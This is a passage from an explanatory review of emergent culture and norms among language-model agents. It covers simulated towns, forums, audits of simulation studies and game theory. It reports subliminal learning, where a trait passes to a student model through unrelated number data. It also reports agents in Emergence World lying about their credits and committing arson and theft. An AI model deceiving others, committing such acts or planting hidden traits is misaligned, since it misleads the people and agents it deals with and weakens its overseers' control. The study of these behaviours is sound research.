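| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated all three games in the larger groups. A small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population cooperates, this happens in one of every 16 groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64.

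These agents were anonymous and could not talk, so none of them could build a reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, another 2026 study, let self-interested agents gossip in a donation game. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip could sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before deciding.

### Retold texts and hidden traits

Copying can change culture even when agents receive no reward. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), each language model in a chain received a text and passed a new version to the next. Biases too small to notice in one version can add up until the texts approach an attractor, a typical form towards which different starting texts drift. If each retelling removed a tenth of the remaining difference between a text's length and the attractor length, about 12% of the original difference would be left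 after 20 retellings. Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors for toxicity than for length. In the iterated learning of languages, codes similarly drift towards patterns that learners can infer.

The same can happen through training. Brinkmann and colleagues describe model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on AI-generated data produce an ever narrower range of outputs. Each new model slightly favours what was already common, so rare kinds of output disappear.

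A trait can even pass from one model to another through data that does not mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trains only on those numbers, which contain no references to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

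Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open-weight Qwen model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If so, the risk depends on how the student is trained as well as on what the data contains. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, which makes the cause harder to establish for the GPT models.

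### From Go programs to Go players

People also learn from AI systems. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. As Brinkmann and colleagues recount, the quality of play had barely improved before 2016 but rose suddenly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol that March. Professionals adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to play moves that differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's innovations.

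The timing is good evidence of AI influence, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The program that scored the play was similar to those the professionals were studying, so a player who adopted such a program's choices would score better even where those choices were wrong. This is less of a concern for moves that players had not copied.

Laboratory experiments suggest when such lessons last. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes a 2022 experiment in which people copied a better but unintuitive solution from an AI system, which later learners did not adopt. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), 15 populations of people included three machine players in the first of five generations, and another 15 had none. The machines' strategy persisted because people rarely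 discovered it on their own but could easily learn it and pass it on. Go professionals are better placed than these participants because they can still consult the programs instead of relying on what earlier players remember.

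## Simulated towns and online communities of language model agents

The naming game and the donor game each allow only a few kinds of decision, so their designers know roughly which outcomes to look for. Since 2023, researchers have also put language model agents into simulated towns and online forums, where they can talk, work, vote or ignore one another. These settings allow more unplanned behaviour, but the agents also receive many more instructions, any of which may have suggested that behaviour.

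### How an agent in Smallville remembers and acts

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game *The Sims*, with 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote a paragraph about each agent's job and relationships, and the software stored each phrase as one of the agent's first memories.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent cannot go over its whole past before each action. The software therefore runs a loop:

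1. The agent observes nearby agents and objects, and the software adds each observation to the memory stream, a dated list of experiences in plain English.
2. The software retrieves the memories that matter most in the current situation.
3. The language model reads them and decides what the agent does or says next.
4. From time to time the model reflects, which means that it draws general conclusions from recent memories.
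5. The model plans the day in outline, breaks the outline into smaller steps, and changes the plan when something unexpected happens.

Reflections and plans also go into the memory stream, so they influence later decisions.

To choose which memories to retrieve, the software gives each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after scaling. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10, and it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. Suppose a neighbour asks an agent about its plans for the evening. Adding recency, importance and relevance, yesterday's party invitation might score 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.4 and this morning's breakfast 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2,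 so the invitation is more likely to be in the model's prompt when it answers.

An agent reflected when the importance ratings of its recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model read the last 100 records, proposed three questions about them, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and wrote down its conclusions. Without reflection, an agent called Klaus said he would like to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

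### The Valentine's Day party

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café from 5 to 7 p.m., and gave another agent, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Over two days of game time, Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them. Maria helped decorate the café and asked Klaus to come as her date. Five agents turned up at the right time.

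Nobody scripted the invitations, and the plan could have failed if Isabella had forgotten to invite others, or if they had forgotten the invitation or decided not to go. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned from human text what people do at a Valentine's party, so the decorations and the date are weak evidence of anything new. The agents' interactions determined who heard about the party and who came.

The researchers also tested agents without some of the memory, reflection and planning functions. Each function made individual agents more believable in interviews, but the tests do not show which functions the party depended on.

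### Roles, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) placed larger groups of agents in a richer world, the building game Minecraft. Each agent ran about ten software modules at once, for tasks such as memory, speech and movement. One module, for social awareness, helped the agent interpret what other agents wanted and felt.

In the first experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes in a village. They shared the goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village, and all knew where to find the farm, the forest and the minerals. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a new "social goal", based partly on what it had concluded about the others. GPT-4o later used these goals to label each agent with a role.

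The agents divided into farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept to one role. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards building fences. When the researchers removed the social modules, the agents' roles became more alike and kept changing. Changing the shared goal also changed the roles. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages told to be martial, and curators and collectors only in artistic ones.

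The comparison is good evidence that the division of labour depended on agents' awareness of one another, because nobody assigned the roles. But the removed modules also supplied material for the social goals from which GPT-4o inferred the roles, so part of the difference may be in how agents described their aims rather than how they divided the work.

In the second experiment, the designers supplied a tax law and a procedure for changing it. Every two minutes, 25 agents received a signal to put 20% of their possessions into a shared chest. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxation. Halfway through, an election manager turned the agents' comments into amendments and held a vote.

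Before the vote, the agents paid about 20% in tax despite the campaigning. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, they voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and then paid 9%. With pro-tax campaigners, payments rose. When the researchers kept the law fixed whatever the agents said, payments stayed the same, so the change in the law caused the change in behaviour. The experiment shows that agents can follow and amend a law, but the designers supplied the law, the ballot and the campaigners.

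*Project Sid* also seeded a religion by starting 20 of the 500 agents in a single simulation as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. It gave the priests a strong drive to convert others. An agent counted as a direct convert once it used the term "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it used "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

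This measure shows that the priests' vocabulary spread, but not that agents converted. An agent that refused to join the Pastafarians would count as a convert if it mentioned them by name. The count also could not fall, because the method never moved an agent back to a lower level of belief.

The same simulation offers a better example of culture that the researchers did not seed. Agents in one town often talked about the environment, while pranks were popular in another. However, the researchers gave the agents random personalities, so the towns may have differed from the start. *Project Sid* concludes that agents built on models trained on human knowledge cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing.

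### Five towns with different models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four companies, whereas all the agents in a society in Smallville and *Project Sid* used models from one. The researchers ran five copies of a town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same map, roles, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

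Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away or steal them.

At the town hall, any agent could propose a law, a new tool, or the removal of another agent. A proposal passed if 70% of all agents supported it, which meant seven in a full town, counting the proposer. The software then carried out the decision.

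The instructions described punching, theft and arson as crimes, but the software did not prevent them, and only other agents could punish them. A later test in a rebuilt version of the world examined what enforcement would change.

The table shows the outcomes. Most of the crime totals come from *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, because Akkil and colleagues plot these totals mainly as curves.

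| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55% to 85% in favour |
| Grok | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | 183 | Few proposals, most approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, all dead within about a week | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 | Most votes of any town, around 55% in favour |

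A town's crime rate did not predict whether its agents survived. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so the Gemini town could burn buildings for two weeks without losing anyone. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke rules but did not earn enough credits to recharge.

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day and added 32 articles to its constitution. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as a rubber stamp, so the town's 98% approval rate may mean the agents agreed too readily. The town was also less honest than its crime figure suggests. Agents told others that they had no credits and were about to die, when records showed they had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such statements in the Claude town and three in the Gemini town. Many were the same claim sent to several agents, and all the deception flagged in the Claude town came from about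 six episodes.

The towns diverged early. By the end of the third day, an automatic classifier had flagged 244 actions as violations in the Grok town, 90 in the Gemini town, 30 in the mixed town, 12 in the GPT-5-mini town and none in the Claude town. The classifier counted some violations that agents only attempted or mentioned, so the ranking of the towns is more reliable than the counts. Akkil and colleagues conclude that each town's outcome was essentially fixed within a week. They based this on finished runs, and forecasting the outcome of a new run is harder.

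### What changed in the mixed town

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. They compared the share of each model's actions that broke a rule in its own town and in the mixed one:

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The increase for Claude comes from one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role committed none in 1,826. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, an agent would have about a one in four chance of committing no violations in that many actions, so the difference is weak evidence that the mixed town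 changed Kade's behaviour. The sequence of events is stronger evidence, because Kade acted against the agent that had burned down its home.

The fall for Grok is much larger, but the agents' roles may explain part of it. In the Grok town, the violence began when Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, who hit back. Flora, the resource strategist, then stole from Anchor. In the mixed town, only Blackbox of the three still ran on Grok, while Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents there. A fair test would keep an agent's role and model the same and change only its neighbours.

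Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues list for the mixed town. According to Huxiu, the two had declared themselves partners, and the remaining agents voted four to one to expel them both, with Mira voting in favour. The vote may explain why crime in the town levelled off at the end, though Akkil and colleagues attribute this to saturation or to restraint among the agents. If so, the agents used an institution supplied by the town's designers to impose a sanction that nobody had planned.

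### How far to trust the comparison

All the towns had the same instructions, so the differences between the single-model towns are reasonable evidence that the choice of model affected the results. They are weaker evidence of how much crime a model would commit elsewhere, because the instructions encouraged conflict. Each agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, while adding that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

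The ideas for some of the laws also came from the agents' instructions. Flora's role description called for taxes and an economy that punishes inaction. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed an "inaction tax", which passed.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern held, but they give figures for only one representative run. They give Flora's arson count as 28 in one place and 56 in another, and they count 237 violations in the mixed town, while Huxiu reports 352. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and the Grok version did no step-by-step reasoning. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* points out that Emergence World is a commercial product of the company that ran the study. The company has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

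### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, similar to Reddit, where they post, comment and vote in communities devoted to particular topics. *Is Moltbook the Next Privacy Issue?* (van Eeden, 2026) described it as a social network exclusively for agents in early February 2026, when it was new. Within weeks it had more than two million registered agents, but only a small share were active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents, which produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

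Garcia found that, as on human forums, a few agents and posts received most of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes did not rise in proportion to the size of a discussion. Such patterns can arise without agents learning anything from one another. If a forum puts popular posts at the top, for example, those posts will attract more comments whatever the agents think of them.

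Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence directly. They used a language model to convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could measure how similar two posts were. For every comment, they compared the commenter's previous posts and later posts with the post it had commented on:

influence = average similarity afterwards − average similarity before

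The results centred on zero, whereas they would usually have been positive if agents had picked up ideas from the posts they discussed. They looked much the same when the researchers replaced each post with a random one from the same day.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups and checked whether the next group moved towards the posts that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly. The posts moved this way no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores. The most prominent agents also changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged.

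These results count against the idea that many agents in constant contact will form a culture. They do not rule out every kind of influence, because the method compares the overall meaning of many posts and could miss a new word or a rule of etiquette. Li and colleagues contrast Moltbook with human societies, but these tests compare it with random posts and shuffled scores. People on a forum may also change little after one comment.

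The findings are relevant to claims that Moltbook's agents founded religions and developed their own norms. If agents hardly influence one another, similar posts are more likely to come from similar models or instructions than from a belief spreading among them. People may have written some of those instructions with a religion in mind. Li and colleagues treat every participant as an agent acting without human involvement, so their tests cannot distinguish an agent's own idea from one its owner supplied.

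### A village of personal agents in California

In June 2026, people attending Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in northern California, received personal AI agents. The organisers' account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, reports that 239 agents took part. The agents answered questions about the programme, signed their owners up for events and negotiated introductions with other agents. The matching system found 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to residents, and 147 led to a conversation.

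A resident built Agent Commons, a public forum for the agents, where they wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". Huxiu describes the constitution as spontaneous, but the agents had people to serve, and their models had presumably been trained on text about constitutions. Cosmos Institute does not say who proposed it, how many of the 239 agents contributed, or whether anyone adopted it. The draft shows that the agents could write rules together, but not whether they followed them.

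An argument on the forum comes closer to a norm, because norms begin with disapproval. Huxiu reports that on 18 June an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the discussions and selling them as content. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversation into a business, and the debate lasted several rounds. Nothing indicates that the objections changed what agents did later. Huxiu also mentions two forum identities that appeared to be talking to each other but were posting from one account, so counting posts or names can overstate how many agents agree.

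An unintended social dilemma also arose in the village. Agents that each worked for their own owner used up a shared supply of credits, much as learning agents had stripped a shared field of apples. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents can serve individuals faithfully and still cause problems for the group.

Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would develop local conventions within a week, such as how to introduce themselves or give credit, and that these would differ between parts of the village. The Cosmos Institute account does not report whether this happened. This prediction would have been a better test of emergence than the constitution, because shared training could not easily explain differences between groups of similar agents.

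### Designed, seeded and emergent

The cases differ in how much their designers specified in advance. In the table, "designed" refers to the software and rules that made an action possible, and "seeded" refers to the goals, beliefs or roles that agents received at the start.

| Case | Designed | Seeded | Arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Memory, reflection and planning | Isabella's party plan and Maria's crush | Who heard, who helped and who came |
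| *Project Sid*: roles | Modules for understanding others | A shared goal for the village | Division of labour |
| *Project Sid*: taxes | Tax law and voting procedure | Campaigners for or against tax | Votes that followed the campaigners |
| *Project Sid*: religion | Conversation and travel | A doctrine and 20 priests | Spread of the priests' vocabulary |
| Emergence World | Credits, town hall and possible crimes | Roles, personalities and a first constitution | Feuds, alliances and an expulsion |
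| Moltbook | Forum and voting | Each agent's instructions | Human-like patterns of activity, with little sign of influence |
| Edge Esmeralda | Personal agents and matching system | Owners' wishes | A draft constitution, a dispute over selling posts and a credit shortage |

Designers can also seed behaviour by accident. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment from October 2026 in which 50 agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol played Minecraft for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds, and later crowded into shelters and rationed scarce food. They managed the shortages by setting up a form of government with written rules, permits and a ration ledger. Their leader was Ada, the agent listed first in the directory of agents, and others asked for Ada's approval before acting.

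## Checking whether a group behaviour is emergent or built in

When agents in a simulated world set up rationing, the cause may be their interactions, a phrase in their instructions, or something the model learned in training. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern alone does not identify the rule that produced it, and so uses interventions, in which researchers change the suspected cause and measure the effect. Researchers did this in hide-and-seek by making the worlds less varied, and in signalling games by swapping the messages. A 2026 audit suggests that most studies of language model societies do not rule out other explanations.

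### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles. The last column of the table gives the share of studies that met each principle, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a breach | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents have names but no backgrounds or personalities | 85.4% |
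| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt tells a lone agent that ten others chose A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of events | Each agent rephrases a rumour and retains nothing | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not ask for the result | A study of fake news tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the study is testing | The prompt labels each pair as friends or enemies, which gives away a famous theory | 37.7% |
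| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data on people | They compare it only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one.

To test Unawareness, the auditors showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. A study failed if at least three of the six models recognised its purpose. Only 10.5% of studies of public goods and shared resources passed, compared with 87.5% of studies of open-ended agent societies, but most of the open-ended studies broke Minimal-Control and none met Realism. In an earlier pilot, older models answered correctly in 50.8% of cases, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so the choice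 of studies may explain part of the difference.

The same six models flagged 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards the expected result. The paper's summary says that these prompts "pre-determined the outcome", which is stronger than the test supports, because the models judged only whether the wording could steer agents. The models also disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% of studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. People judged 33 of the simulations too, and their agreement with the models averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged personality descriptions that people considered legitimate.

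### Five experiments run again

Rerunning an experiment without the suspected cause gives better evidence than judging its prompt. The auditors did this for five studies with public code, a violation of Minimal-Control or Unawareness, and a claim of human-like behaviour. Because they chose the studies by these criteria, the results do not show how many of the 576 findings would fail the same test.

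In the first study, 30 agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo discussed the news, and two of them started with a false story. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing beliefs. After 20 rounds, an average of 56% believed the story, while 33% still did without that instruction. A gap of 16 points remained when the auditors reworded the prompts, so the instruction explains much of the belief.

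The second study tested balance theory, which predicts that relations among three people settle into certain patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt told three Llama 3 agents who liked whom, and asked each one whether its opinion of each of the others would be positive or negative. In the new version, the agents had distinct personalities and had to infer the relations from conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%. Agents that were friendly with two agents who disliked each other typically remarked on the imbalance but kept both friends. Conversation alone made almost no difference, but the fall reached 14 points with distinct personalities and 26 with hidden relations. The new version also replaced the positive-or-negative answers with free descriptions scored by a program, so some of the fall may come from the change in measurement.

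In the telephone game, 15 agents had instructions to pass on a message as accurately as possible. When the auditors removed that instruction, the meaning drifted faster, and the drift was not clearly different from that of agents instructed to be as inaccurate as possible. In the fourth study, on herd behaviour, the prompt stated how many others had chosen a different answer. GPT-4o mini was less likely to change its answer when it had to learn the others' views by talking to them.

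The fifth result survived. In the original study, agents joined a social network one at a time and saw how many friends each member had before choosing their own. This produced a heavy-tailed pattern, in which a few agents have very many friends and most have few. In the new version, each newcomer talked to every member, formed a one-sentence impression of each, and chose up to three friends without seeing any counts. The number of agents with k friends still fell roughly as

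k^(−α)

with α (alpha) at 2.13, compared with 1.90 in a repeat of the original design. When α is 2, agents with 20 friends are a quarter as common as agents with ten. The two values are statistically indistinguishable, so popularity does not need to be visible for this pattern to form. The new version had 300 agents instead of the original 2,500 because the number of conversations grows with the square of the group's size.

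*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under stricter conditions, but in the two experiments with the clearest figures, the effect shrank by about two fifths. Several of the re-runs also used models from 2023 or 2024, which may respond to instructions differently from current ones.

### Claims about people and claims about AI groups

The audit covers claims about human society and excludes studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves. This matters for the findings on conventions and norms. Although 24 copies of one model represent a village poorly, they reasonably represent the agents at a company that runs 24 copies of one assistant. A breach of Profile or Realism doesn't undermine a claim about those agents.

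Minimal-Control still applies, since behaviour that the prompt asked for is not emergent in any group. Unawareness is less straightforward. If agents recognise a social dilemma and play it as a textbook recommends, the result is weak evidence about people, but deployed agents might do the same. Recognition is then one possible cause of the group's behaviour, as in the dispute over the naming game.

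Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that simulations should explain social patterns and suggest hypotheses, and should not aim mainly to replicate or predict a society. Their main concern is that language models behave like an "average persona", with less variety than real people. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed assessed this variety, and most of those found less of it than among humans. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports an example from a repeated social dilemma on a network, in which the models matched the overall course of human cooperation but did not fully reproduce how individuals differed or adapted.

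Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, consider language model agents well suited to serious games, and acceptable for exploring hypotheses if the patterns hold across runs, paraphrases and models. They want the models confined to parts of a simulation with explicit rules when the aim is to explain causes, and they find no support for precise forecasts. These objections concern forecasts about people, but low variety is a property to measure when the subject is a group of AI agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that such groups need theories and methods of their own.

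### Robustness audits

The formatting of a prompt can also change how agents behave, even when nobody intended it as an instruction. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of matching agents, each described as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when this description was a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time when the same content was a descriptive bullet list. Across three formats, the largest difference in cooperation was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed most of the problem.

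The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted opponents, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. A likely reason is that one agent's defection provokes the other's. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude and Gemini but weakened it for DeepSeek. A behaviour can therefore depend on interaction and still result from an arbitrary choice of format.

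The same researchers argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. A study that suggests a hypothesis should show that its result does not depend on one prompt, run or model. A study that explains a cause needs more checks, and one that advises on policy needs the most. Varying the requirement in this way partly answers the objection that full audits cost too much for small laboratories. The researchers answer the objection that every method is sensitive to such choices by arguing that other fields have developed standard checks for them. They reply to the view that simulations should only generate hypotheses by saying that people already use them to test policies. That is a good reason to demand checks, but a result that survives every rewording of the prompt can still be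 wrong about how people behave.

To use the audit card, researchers state the claim and decide in advance what would count as preserving it. They then vary the design and judge the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. If an echo chamber forms only when like-minded agents start out connected, the claim is scope-limited, because real networks also differ in this way. If cooperation depends on whether bullet points are used, the claim is implementation-sensitive.

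Repeating an experiment on interacting agents means repeating the whole run, because the agents in a run influence one another. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a Qwen3 model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then take an unrelated personality questionnaire. Summed over five traits, their answers had shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same briefing but no discussion. Treating the eight copies as independent could make the sample seem almost twice as large as it was.

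Zheng and colleagues also had some agents work alone but write as much as those in conversation. This produced about three quarters of the extra shift, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers who use only a control in which agents do nothing can therefore attribute to conversation an effect that mostly comes from writing a lot of text.

### Following a norm or matching a pattern

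These checks can show that interaction produced a behaviour, but not that the behaviour is a norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026) propose three tests in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that make no assumptions about what happens inside an agent:

1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more alike across the group?
2. **Social maintenance.** Does the regularity disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? If not, did such pressure maintain it earlier in the same group?
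3. **Multiple equilibria.** Do groups in similar conditions settle on different behaviours?

Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one pool, but this behaviour fails the second test because the landscape alone explains it. The race for speed among high-frequency trading firms passes the second test, since each firm's speed costs its rivals money. It fails the third because firms in every market end up pushing towards the highest speed technology allows.

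Language models that give up a correct answer to agree with a majority can fail the second test too. In the experiment that Anagnou and Salge examine, the majority consisted of lines in a prompt, which could not react to the model. They call this an emulated regularity, since the model reproduces a human habit without the social pressure that created it. The naming game passes all three tests, because both agents lose points for a mismatch and different groups can settle on different names. But the largest simulated groups always chose the same word, so there it fails the third test. The experimenters also supplied the points, so the game shows that models can maintain a norm but not which norms they would form without that reward.

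In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can tell an enforced rule from a habit. A newcomer had to answer difficult questions, and two established agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The 48 rules were arbitrary, so the newcomer was unlikely to know them from training. Agents with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even with a frontier model. They did better with a module that edited each message to fit the community's rule.

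The established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lowercase. Newcomers who followed the rule better also copied more of these habits. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell steeply. This is good evidence of pattern-matching, but only for one newcomer joining a settled group.

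An agent would give better evidence of norm-following if it learned an unfamiliar rule from how others react, dropped unenforced habits when they put it at a disadvantage, and changed its behaviour when the enforced rule changed. Researchers would have to measure its actions because, as Anagnou and Salge warn, an agent may apologise when sanctioned and then repeat the behaviour.

### A worked checklist

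Suppose researchers put 12 copies of a model in a simulated workshop with a few shared tools. By day 30 of a single run, the agents return 90% of the tools by nightfall and refuse to lend to any agent that returns tools late. The researchers announce that a norm has emerged. A reviewer notices the instruction to "be considerate" in the agents' prompt and asks for five checks. All the figures are invented, and those in the first four rows are averages over 20 complete runs.

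| Check | What the researchers do | Tools back by nightfall | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | Remove "be considerate" | 80% | The phrase may have added about ten points |
| Control without interaction | Use the neutral prompt, but have each agent work and write alone for as many turns | 45% | Interaction adds about 35 points |
| Reworded prompts | Present the same facts as a paragraph, a list and a table, and call the workshop a library | 76% to 83% | The wording matters little |
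| Several models | Repeat the group and its control with two more models | Gains of 31 and 2 points over the controls | The claim holds for two of the three models |
| Repeated runs | Examine the 20 neutral-prompt runs separately, counting each as one result | Above 75% in 18 runs, below 50% in two | The behaviour is usual but not certain |

The researchers can now say that interaction made two of the three models return tools more reliably. To find out whether this is a norm, they remove the option of refusing a loan. Returns fall to 47%, close to the rate for agents working alone, so the refusals were maintaining the behaviour. But every group that developed a deadline chose nightfall, possibly because the workshop closes at night, so the result fails the test of multiple equilibria. If the researchers keep the workshop open around the clock and some groups settle on noon while others settle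 on midnight, they will have much better evidence of a norm.

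## How far group behaviour can be predicted

Before opening the workshop in the last example, its builders might want to predict which lending rules would last once the agents had adopted them, which of those rules the group would reach, when the group would change, and exactly what the agents would do, including any trick for getting round the rule. They can often use theory to work out which outcomes are stable from the payoffs alone. They can sometimes also predict which one the group will reach, if they know where it starts. Theory is much less useful for predicting timing and concrete behaviour.

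### A stag hunt

The definition of an equilibrium does not describe how a group reaches one. Replicator dynamics adds a rule of movement, in which strategies that earn more than the group's average spread and the others shrink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it as follows. Let x be the share of a large group that uses a strategy, W that strategy's average payoff, and W̄ the average payoff of the whole group. The share in the next generation is

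x′ = x × W / W̄

A new generation can mean offspring, or the same agents after some have switched to a more successful strategy. If the changes are small, the rule becomes a smooth equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978:

dx/dt = x(W − W̄) / W̄

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) applies this to a story from Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to their posts, but either can catch a hare alone.

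| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a share x of the group hunts stag and partners meet at random, a stag hunter earns 4x on average and a hare hunter always earns 3. Hunting stag earns more when 4x > 3, so the tipping point is three quarters. If 80% hunt stag, they earn 3.2 against a group average of 3.16, and the next generation has 0.8 × 3.2 / 3.16 = 81% stag hunters. If 70% hunt stag, they earn 2.8 against an average of 2.86, and their share falls to 68.5%. The first group ends with everyone hunting stag and the second with nobody hunting stag. A group at exactly 75% is also in equilibrium, but the slightest change in the share moves it towards one of these two outcomes.

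The two stable states can therefore be predicted from the payoffs, but which one the group reaches depends on where it starts. Under the majority force law for language models, the initial lead can similarly decide which opinion wins when the force is strong.

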